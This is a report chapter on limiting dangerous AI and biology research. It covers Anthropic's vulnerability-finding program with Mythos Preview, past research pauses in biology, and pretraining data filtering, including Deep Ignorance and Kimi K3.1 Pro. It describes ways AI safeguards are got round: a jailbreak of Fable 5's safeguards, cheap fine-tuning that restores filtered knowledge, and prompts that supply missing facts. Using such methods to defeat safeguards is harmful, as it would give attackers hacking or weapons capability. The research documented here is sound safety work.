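The partners found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual.

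Open-source software improved more slowly. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 projects, and Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated serious. Security firms and Anthropic's staff had checked 1,752 of them and found that about 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were both real and serious. Checking takes time because someone must reproduce each flaw, judge how bad it is and write a report. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the developers, who had repaired 75, or 14 per cent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives a lower repair rate of 6 per cent, or 97 of 1,596 reported flaws. Its count apparently includes less serious flaws.

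Schneier found the low number of repairs suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic had already explained in its update that publishing the details before the repairs were ready would put users at risk. It added that most developers were still early in their 90 days and that some repair flaws without announcing it. But it also admitted that a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and that some volunteer developers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

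Companies that repaired their own code moved faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used a public model, Opus 4.7, to repair over 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is far more than the open-source repairs Anthropic could count from Mythos Preview's much longer search. In this case, the shortage of people to check and repair flaws mattered more than limited access to the best model.

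Another difficulty, shown by GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits, is that a published patch reveals where the flaw was, and attackers can use it against anyone who has not yet installed the update. Defenders who patch more flaws also reveal more of them. A head start therefore helps users only if they get the update before an attacker turns the patch into an exploit, and AI has made writing such exploits much quicker.

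### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Anthropic could have avoided the problems with contractors, jailbreaks and distillers by letting only its own staff use Mythos Preview. But Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the company was already too cautious. He thought keeping models for internal use was risky, because a company learns much more about a model when the public uses it. He urged Anthropic to release Mythos even if it refused too many hacking questions or passed risky ones to a weaker model, which is roughly how Fable 5 later worked.

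The first days of Fable 5 partly support his view. Testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before launch, and Amazon's researchers still reported a new weakness within three days. But the episode also shows the danger of relying on public release to find weaknesses, since a more serious jailbreak could have given criminals the model's full hacking ability before Anthropic noticed.

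Keeping a model internal removes that danger but leaves several others. A spy or a disloyal employee can still steal the weights, and the model can still act in ways its makers did not intend. Delaney and Acharya warn that outsiders are also less likely to notice either problem. Secrecy at one company doesn't stop another from training a similar model and releasing it without safeguards.

Anthropic could have used some of the waiting time without sharing the model. Anthropic found the flaw in OpenBSD on its own by scanning public code, and could have done the same for thousands of other open-source programs. But it could not inspect the private code of a bank or a power company without that company's help, and only the company could install the fixes.

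## Pauses on dangerous biology experiments

Anthropic limited who could use Claude Mythos Preview, but only after training it. Biologists have several times tried limiting research instead, by stopping certain experiments temporarily or permanently. Scientists called two of these pauses themselves, in 1974 and 2012, and observed both. The US government called another in 2014 by withholding funding, but critics say some of the most dangerous work continued. The latest, from December 2024, concerns an organism nobody has made yet.

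### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Some of the scientists involved worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking other scientists to put off two types of experiment until someone had assessed the dangers. One type would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other would put DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. They urged care with some other work but did not ask anyone to stop it.

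The signatories had no power over anyone, although they were a committee of the National Academy of Sciences and included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed much of the technique. They also proposed an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. The participants agreed to resume most of the work under strict rules, with heavier precautions for riskier experiments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025), these rules influenced the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The American moratorium lasted from 1974 to 1976, according to Grady's *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (2012). The guidelines have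 lasted much longer, and NIH did not publish a draft policy to replace them until August 2026 (NIH, 2026).

Western laboratories seem to have kept to the pause, but Soviet scientists carried on with recombinant DNA experiments.

The pause was easier to maintain because it was narrow and everyone expected it to end. Stopping also cost little money. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) notes that the techniques had no practical application yet, though it predicts important ones. In 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, which later made human insulin in bacteria. Investors would have opposed a pause called a few years later.

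### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people or spreads between them. But it killed more than 60 per cent of those known to have caught it in the early 2000s, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. By 2011 two laboratories had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the animals usually used to model human flu. Ron Fouchier led the team at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They wanted to learn which mutations health officials should look for in wild viruses. Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

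Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The editors consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board's main reason, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, was that the benefits for vaccines and for monitoring birds did not justify the risk of helping someone make a weapon. The government passed this request to the journals on 20 December, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* explains that certain authorised researchers would still get the full methods.

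The government was trying to limit access only after the research was finished. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* points out that there was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research at this stage because of possible misuse. In February 2012, at a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The government then asked the board to look at revised papers, with more information about how easily the viruses spread. The board reversed itself and recommended publishing both papers in full.

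The board had concluded that the research was less dangerous than it first seemed. One member, Ken Berns of the University of Florida, gave a second reason for its decision in *One Study, Two Paths*. There was no good international system for sending the details to the people who needed them, and "no agency was willing to take it on". Microsoft's team had such a system in 2025 because IBBIS agreed to hold its protein data and vet applicants. In 2012 the board would have had to set one up within weeks for public health laboratories worldwide.

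*Nature* printed Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012 and *Science* printed Fouchier's in June. The attempt at secrecy lasted less than six months. Secrecy might not have protected the methods for much longer anyway, since two teams had got similar results at about the same time and Fouchier had already told a conference that the experiment worked.

The dispute also led Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues to agree, on 20 January 2012, to pause some experiments for 60 days. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, they would do no research likely to make highly dangerous H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, and no experiments with live viruses already known to spread between ferrets. They could continue other work on H5N1. Fouchier acknowledged that they acted partly because they feared the government might otherwise step in, according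 to *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, an article from CIDRAP's news service at the University of Minnesota.

The researchers extended the pause, which lasted a year. No signatory is known to have broken it, but nobody was inspecting their laboratories. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that some countries had reviewed their safety conditions and others nearly had. In January 2013, forty researchers, including Fouchier and García-Sastre, declared the pause over in a letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. They reasoned that a transmissible H5N1 virus might emerge in nature anyway, so the benefits of studying it outweighed the risks. That may be right, but the researchers who wanted to do the experiments were also the ones who decided they were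 now safe enough.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The pause covered influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It applied only to government funding, so a laboratory with private or foreign money could continue, though doing so might hurt its chances of future grants. The government lifted the pause in 2017 and set up a panel in the Department of Health and Human Services to review the riskiest proposals.

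Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reports critics' complaints that these measures had little effect. NIH kept funding experiments on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China throughout the pause, and the panel never reviewed them after 2017. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in all and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. Britschgi writes for *Reason*, a libertarian magazine that is hostile to this research. NIH officials don't dispute that the agency funded the Wuhan work, but they have denied that it counted as gain-of-function research under the rules, a definition that NIH itself applied.

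### What counts as gain of function

Taken literally, "gain of function" means any new ability that a scientist gives an organism. That includes engineering bacteria to make insulin or adapting a flu virus to grow faster in eggs so that a company can produce more vaccine. Officials have tried to narrow the term. They can list dangerous pathogens, but a list misses a harmless virus that an experiment makes dangerous. They can ask what the scientist intends, but that could miss the bird flu experiments, which were intended to help prevent a pandemic. The result of the experiment matters most, but nobody knows it for certain until someone has done the experiment, so officials have to guess what a mutation will do, and virologists often disagree about that.

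The Biden administration wrote a new policy in 2024 to clarify which projects needed extra review. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House accuses researchers of using subjective readings of earlier policies to evade oversight.

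The definition caused problems again within weeks. In June, NIH's *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) announced that the agency would suspend existing projects until the new policy was ready, and end those in "countries of concern" such as China. The notice applied to research that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. In July NIH suspended 40 projects. Britschgi reports that many involved bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public, and that hardly any involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a leading critic of gain-of-function research, accused NIH's virology staff of not reporting the dangerous projects they oversaw. If he is right, NIH stopped much fairly safe work while dozens of riskier projects continued.

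The replacement came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, drops the list of pathogens and defines dangerous research by seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
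- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that has died out

The government will not fund research that seeks one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if it could also seriously harm society. If the outcome is only possible, meaning that experts would give it more than a trivial chance, an independent board must first check that the project is not forbidden. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticised such work, thinks the 2011 bird flu experiments would clearly be forbidden, and he welcomes that.

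But most experiments are less clear-cut than those two, and scientists must now classify their own proposals. Anyone who fails to recognise and report forbidden research can lose all federal funding for the life sciences for up to five years. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not covered. The American Society for Microbiology (2026) called the line between the two categories ambiguous and warned that broad definitions with heavy penalties would hold back work on infectious diseases. Under the earlier policies, scientists with borderline projects had reason to call them harmless. Now they may find it safer to drop them, which would prevent some useful experiments as well as some dangerous ones.

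The policy also has gaps. It covers only federally funded research, because stopping privately funded research as well would require a new law. Universities that receive federal money must still report similar work paid for by others. The policy does not forbid purely computational research, including the use of software to design new organisms, unless a foreign country or institution of concern is involved.

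The new rules were to start in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still listed a pause on the projects NIH had identified, to last until the agency set its own requirements. So 18 months after the executive order, American policy was in practice still a temporary suspension.

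### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form for its proteins and the same form for its DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognise it, and the organisms that eat bacteria might not be able to digest it. The Congressional Research Service describes the fear that it could spread lethal infections unchecked through a large share of plant and animal species.

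In December 2024 an international group of scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror life, published a warning in *Science* and called for a moratorium on making mirror organisms. They did not believe that anyone was still actively trying to make a mirror bacterium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Some scientists at the time thought that making one was more than ten years away. But the moratorium may get harder to keep. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board found that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, since laboratories had already built several of the basic parts, according to BBC Science Focus.

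Funders and governments have since supported the call. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, and two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they will not fund work to create mirror organisms, as ECOticias reports. Under the American policy of July 2026, creating a mirror organism counts as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal money is no longer available for it either. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has proposed an international code of conduct, with promises from scientists and funders, as a first step towards government action.

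This limit is easier to define than the one on gain of function, because a living mirror cell either exists or doesn't. The useful research in the field doesn't require one. Mirror versions of single proteins, for example, may make good drugs because they last longer in the body. Limits on the steps toward a mirror cell are harder to define. Other biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch, and anyone who combined their methods with a full set of mirror parts might be able to make a mirror cell. The Carnegie Endowment wants more discussion before anyone regulates those technologies.

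The argument over bird flu began when the virus was already safely in two laboratories. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that with mirror life, waiting until the first successful experiment might be too late, because nobody could be sure of containing the organism. They also acknowledge that someone who doubts the danger, expects to control it, or wants a weapon might still try to create it.

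Their remedy is nearly the opposite of Szilard's in 1939. They consider secrecy unworkable, because the materials and skills exist all over the world, and likely to make rivals suspicious. They want the United States to share its assessments of the risk openly, especially with China, and to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying. The promise makes sense because a mirror bacterium would endanger the country that made it as much as any enemy. A country would find it much harder to make such a promise about a weapon it could expect to control.

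### The Soviet weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Countries began signing it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference. It was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons of mass destruction, but it did not provide for inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in an organisation called Biopreparat, which claimed to make medical products. It employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites and worked on anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Foreign governments learned much of what they knew about Biopreparat from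 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

One of the convention's main parties had broken it for about two decades. Foreign governments suspected this, but a biological weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory from outside, and they had no right to inspect. The convention still had some effect, since no country now admits to having biological weapons. But the countries that obeyed it gave up work that their main rival continued, and they could not confirm that it was doing so.

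The pauses of 1974 and 2012 had no inspectors either, but they probably needed them less, because scientists do this kind of research to publish it. A virologist who broke the H5N1 pause could not have published the result without revealing the violation to colleagues. Biopreparat's scientists did not face this pressure, because they worked for a state that wanted no publications.

### Laboratories, funders and profit

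The pauses that held had several things in common, and AI research at the leading companies shares few of them:

| Work | Who could do it | Who paid | Profit at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small, mostly academic field | Mostly governments | No products yet |
| H5N1 transmission, 2012 | Two teams had succeeded | The US government, for both teams | Little |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Nobody yet | Public agencies and foundations | Little for a living cell, more for single molecules |
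| Leading AI models, 2026 | A few companies, with others months behind | Investors and customers | Very large |

Because of the unilateralist's curse, a pause is more likely to hold when only a few teams could break it. AI comes closest to meeting this condition, since only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models. The condition holds less well for algorithmic insights, which a small team can sometimes find and test cheaply.

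The bird flu work had a single main funder, which could stop it without passing a law. Even Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands depended on American money, and the fear of losing government support helped persuade the researchers to stop voluntarily. No agency could stop AI companies this way, because they raise their money privately, so a freeze on government grants would mostly affect universities. The closest equivalent to a shared funder is the firms that sell chips and computing time, but they profit when more people train models, as Google's free computing for the GPT-2 replications showed.

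AI most clearly fails to meet the condition about profit. The flu researchers lost a year of experiments, but few risked losing a discovery to someone else, because their main competitors had signed the same letter. An AI company that paused alone would lose customers to its rivals within months. Even if all the American companies paused together, they would have to trust foreign ones to do the same, and limits on AI research are hard to verify.

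As with gain-of-function research, it would be hard to define which AI research is dangerous enough to pause. A rule against research on hacking would not have covered Mythos Preview, whose hacking skill came, by Anthropic's account, from general progress. A rule against making models better at coding might have covered it, but would also have stopped much of the industry's ordinary work. As with a mutated virus, the developers could be sure what the model could do only after they had made it.

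## AI models trained without dangerous knowledge

A developer can keep building more capable models without teaching them a particular subject, such as the biology of dangerous viruses. Before training, it removes text on that subject so that the model learns very little about it. This method, called data filtering, is a narrow research limit. The facts remain in journals and on websites, but the developer does not produce a model that anyone could use to learn them. Filtering matters most for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can remove its other safeguards. Experiments since 2025 suggest that filtering works fairly well for specialised facts, although someone willing to pay for further training can restore them, and less well for skills such as hacking.

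### Filtering step by step

The developer first has to choose a subject to leave out and decide what it covers. This is awkward in biology because vaccine researchers and weapon makers need many of the same papers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from the nonprofit EleutherAI and UK AISI, used example documents to set the boundary. The team started with 24,453 documents that other researchers had collected as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons.

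The next step is to find similar documents among the hundreds of millions in the training text. The team had a language model list telltale terms from the examples, and a simple program then searched every document for those terms. About 92 per cent of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed with very little computation. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then judge the rest by context, since an article that mentions pathogens may be about washing salad.

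Every classifier makes mistakes, and because dangerous documents are rare, even a good classifier can remove more harmless documents than dangerous ones. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a million are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It will remove 950 dangerous documents and 9,990 harmless ones, and leave 50 dangerous ones in place. A stricter setting might catch 99 per cent and wrongly flag 5 per cent. It would leave only 10 dangerous documents but remove nearly 50,000 harmless ones.

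The developer removes the flagged documents and usually replaces them with an equal amount of harmless text. In one version of their experiment, O'Brien and colleagues used documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept plenty of ordinary science in the training data. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. But the developer then has to train the model from scratch, so correcting a mistake in the filter afterwards is expensive.

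Finally, the developer tests the model on the missing subject, on related subjects it should still know, and on general knowledge. Researchers also train an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data for comparison. If the weights will be public, the developer needs to try to restore the missing knowledge, because other people will try to do so.

### What *Deep Ignorance* found

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter used no classifier and removed every document the keyword list flagged, about 8 per cent of those in the main stage of training.

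The team measured the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on these questions, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so the team removed those that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version of the test in which the model rated each answer separately and could not compare them. On this version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They showed no measurable loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

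The team then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of text. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after the main training, usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. This is probably because the earlier safeguards only suppress knowledge that is still in the weights, so a little training brings it back, while a filtered model has to learn the subject for the first time. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles also undid one of the earlier safeguards but did not affect the filtered models.

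Even so, 10,000 steps is not much of a barrier. All four of the team's fine-tuning attacks took a total of about 17 hours on two chips. From this, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard would take less than 100 dollars' worth of computing. The estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues think the text could be the main obstacle, since their harmless stand-in documents and questions cost over 200,000 dollars to produce. They published their models but not the documents their filter had removed, which would have saved an attacker much of the sorting.

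Even without further training, a model that has never learned a dangerous fact can use it if a person or a search tool supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given each summary along with its question. They argue that the model adds little in this case, because a person who can find the passage could read it themselves. That is reasonable for a single fact, but less so for a novice who needs the model to explain a difficult paper or combine several.

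Filtering worked better when combined with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a subject. Models with both safeguards could no longer make good use of the summaries. But no combination of safeguards resisted fine-tuning and supplied information used together. The team also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching models false biology, but this often raised their scores on the real questions.

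O'Brien has since written that filtering alone cannot make open-weight models safe. He worries that companies are treating it as a robust solution, and he expects even aggressive filtering to fail as models become more capable.

### More precise filters

Anthropic tried filtering at about the same time, with a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. The model's score on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. Its other abilities did not drop significantly. The team didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

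The team also found that a filter is hard to judge before training with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model working from written instructions, did best at classifying their test documents. But when they used it to recheck the documents their main classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about weapons than one trained without any filter. The team suspects that the test documents, which an AI had written, differ too much from real web pages.

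Filtering can be more precise if it removes passages instead of whole documents. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 almost entirely on English pages, but it still picked up some French from sentences quoted in them. Dangerous knowledge could get through a document filter in the same way. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, it was no better than an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th.

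Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of much larger ones. Filtering tokens also made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions. The model trained without whole documents learned this poorly, refusing ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated normal training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. With a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the lost ability as after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the models in *Deep Ignorance*, the computing for an attack would still cost less than 2,000 dollars.

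### Removing knowledge for some users only

Filtering denies knowledge of a subject to everyone, including the scientists who need it. A company could train one model with virology and another without, but that would double the cost. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a cheaper method, developed with the research company AE Studio. It adds a separate group of neurons to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, only the virology group changes, so most of that knowledge collects there and the developer can later delete the group. With four groups, each kept or deleted, a single training run yields 16 possible versions of the model.

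In tests on models with up to five billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as never training on the subject, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its products and is not sure it ever will. The method also turns a research limit back into an access limit, because the company would produce the complete model and then have to protect it from theft, as it does with Claude Mythos.

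*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues against removing dangerous knowledge because that knowledge shares so many words and ideas with useful science. It proposes keeping dangerous sentences in the training text and putting a special marker before each one, as part of teaching the model what to refuse. This keeps the model useful to scientists but leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights. Chen and colleagues warn that a jailbreak may extract knowledge from models trained with similar labels. The method is therefore much better suited to a company that can monitor how people use its model than to one that publishes the weights.

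Filtering could also be used for political censorship, according to *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), because a filter that can remove virology can also remove historical events or whole viewpoints. Someone who manipulates public data could affect other developers' models without those developers knowing. Publishing the list of excluded subjects would make such abuse easier to notice, but companies reveal little about their filters. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, who heads EleutherAI and worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the big companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work, which she attributed to competition and worries about copyright.

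### Evo 2 and other biological models

Some AI models are trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They help biologists predict what a mutation will do or design new molecules. Most are open-weight and fairly small, so many laboratories can run and alter them. Evo 2 is one of the best-known DNA models. Its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals, plants and fungi).

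Maiwald and colleagues report that Black and colleagues had earlier improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities by training it further. Nobody has a version of Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data for comparison, so it is unclear how much ability the filter removed or how much of it the further training restored.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of different sizes with and without data on viruses. Removing the data made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and hardly affected the rest. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered ones got much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but the filtered ones improved only 36 per cent as much. On other proteins, the filtered models improved 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones.

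However, further training restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took between 47 and 79 dollars of computing. The cost rose with model size and might become an obstacle for much larger models. These tests measured how well the models handled viral proteins in general, not whether they could help anyone cause harm. The team treated even this result as a possible information hazard. They published it to show that other safeguards were needed, but withheld the models, the filtered data and the code for the further training.

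### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. The company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to make the model worse at hacking before releasing its weights. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

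The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that Moonshot had found hacking material in two late stages of training. Some was in the text for mid-training, which follows the main training. The rest was in the reinforcement learning, where the model had practised finding flaws in software. The company removed both and kept the general coding training.

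It then tested how well the model could find and exploit flaws in a controlled environment:

| Model | Score on Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the filter | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The filter doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the released model still scored 81 per cent, far above the 33 per cent reported for its predecessor, Kimi K3 (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The unfiltered version gained 57.5 points over Kimi K3, and the filter removed 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. Most of the improvement apparently came from training that was not specifically about hacking.

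Kimi K3 was not especially dangerous by the standards of mid-2026. British and American government testers instructed it to attack a simulated company network, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempt. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, according to NIST, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the new model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of types of tasks. The base had probably already learned a good deal about computer security from ordinary web pages. Moonshot's filter could not remove that knowledge, and the additional training may have taught the model to use it better. A model filtered from the beginning might have scored lower. The result shows that removing the obvious material at a late stage is not enough,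 but it doesn't prove that a model can learn to hack without ever reading about hacking.

### Why facts are easier to leave out than skills

Finding a flaw in a program mostly takes the same skills as writing a good one. A model has to read code closely, work out what the code will do with unexpected input, and test that prediction. A developer cannot remove these skills without ruining the model for ordinary programming. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from the same general skills.

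A fact about a particular virus is different because someone had to discover it in a laboratory, and even a very intelligent reader could not work it out from books on other subjects. It may also appear in only a few documents. O'Brien and colleagues use a similar distinction to explain why filtering training data has done badly at preventing rude or hateful text. A model can pick up a general tendency from almost anything it reads, but precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training text. The protein models also fit this explanation, because they did badly on virus families missing from their training data and could not compensate with what they had learned from other families.

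A model can also practice hacking in a way that it cannot practice growing a virus. It can attack a test program thousands of times an hour and learn at once whether each attempt worked, much as DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned mathematics from problems with checkable answers. A model could therefore still learn to hack through general practice with software, even if its developer filtered out every document about hacking.

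The distinction is only partial, because making a biological weapon also takes skill, including tacit knowledge of laboratory work, and a hacker benefits from knowing the details of a particular program. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be so mixed up with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Removing hacking skill from a model would also hurt defenders, and Moonshot argued that open-weight models help organisations check old software that gets little attention.

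### Grading biological data by risk

If a model needs specific data to become dangerous, and anyone with that data can undo a filter for under 100 dollars, it makes sense to control the data too. *Securing dual-use pathogen data of concern* (Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five levels, according to how much each kind would add to the dangerous abilities of an AI model trained on it. Access would become stricter as the risk rises, so most biologists could carry on as before, and only people with a good reason to use the most dangerous data would get it. Similarly, laboratories already apply stricter safety rules to more dangerous organisms.

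This would limit access to data used to train AI models. It would support filtering because developers could use the levels to decide what to leave out, and people who wanted to add the data back would have trouble getting it. The results from protein models give some reason to think it could work, because the models did not learn about a missing family of viruses from data on other families. But this also means that restricting data on one family would do little to limit what a model can learn about the rest.

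Most of the relevant data is already public, which is the main difficulty with restricting access to it. For that reason, Maiwald and colleagues did not include the cost of finding it in their estimate. Nobody can take back a sequence that laboratories around the world have downloaded, so restrictions would be most useful for data that scientists have not yet produced or published. Someone would also have to vet the people who apply for access, as IBBIS does for Microsoft's protein data. The restrictions would delay researchers who need the data for vaccines and treatments.

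### Limiting knowledge and control instead of intelligence

In November 2026, Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, made a more general argument for such limits in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. According to Luuk, an AI system would need knowledge of the relevant facts and procedures, as well as intelligence, to do something catastrophic. It would also need control, meaning the actions that its tools and permissions allow it to take.

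Luuk scores intelligence (*I*), knowledge (*K*) and control (*C*) from 0 to 1 and combines them as *IKC* + *KC* + *C*. The terms cover, in order, what a system can do by discovering something new, by following known procedures, and through sheer power. If all three scores are 0.8, the total is about 1.95. Halving intelligence lowers it by 13 per cent, halving knowledge by 30 per cent, and halving control by 50 per cent.

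This formula is built on the assumption that control and knowledge matter more than intelligence, so it can't establish that they do. Control appears in every term, knowledge in two and intelligence in only one. The argument depends on the reasons for building the formula that way. Luuk's main example is Archimedes, who was brilliant but could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked two thousand years of mathematics and measurements. Similarly, a superintelligent system could not work out an unknown fact about the physical world without an experiment, and experiments take time.

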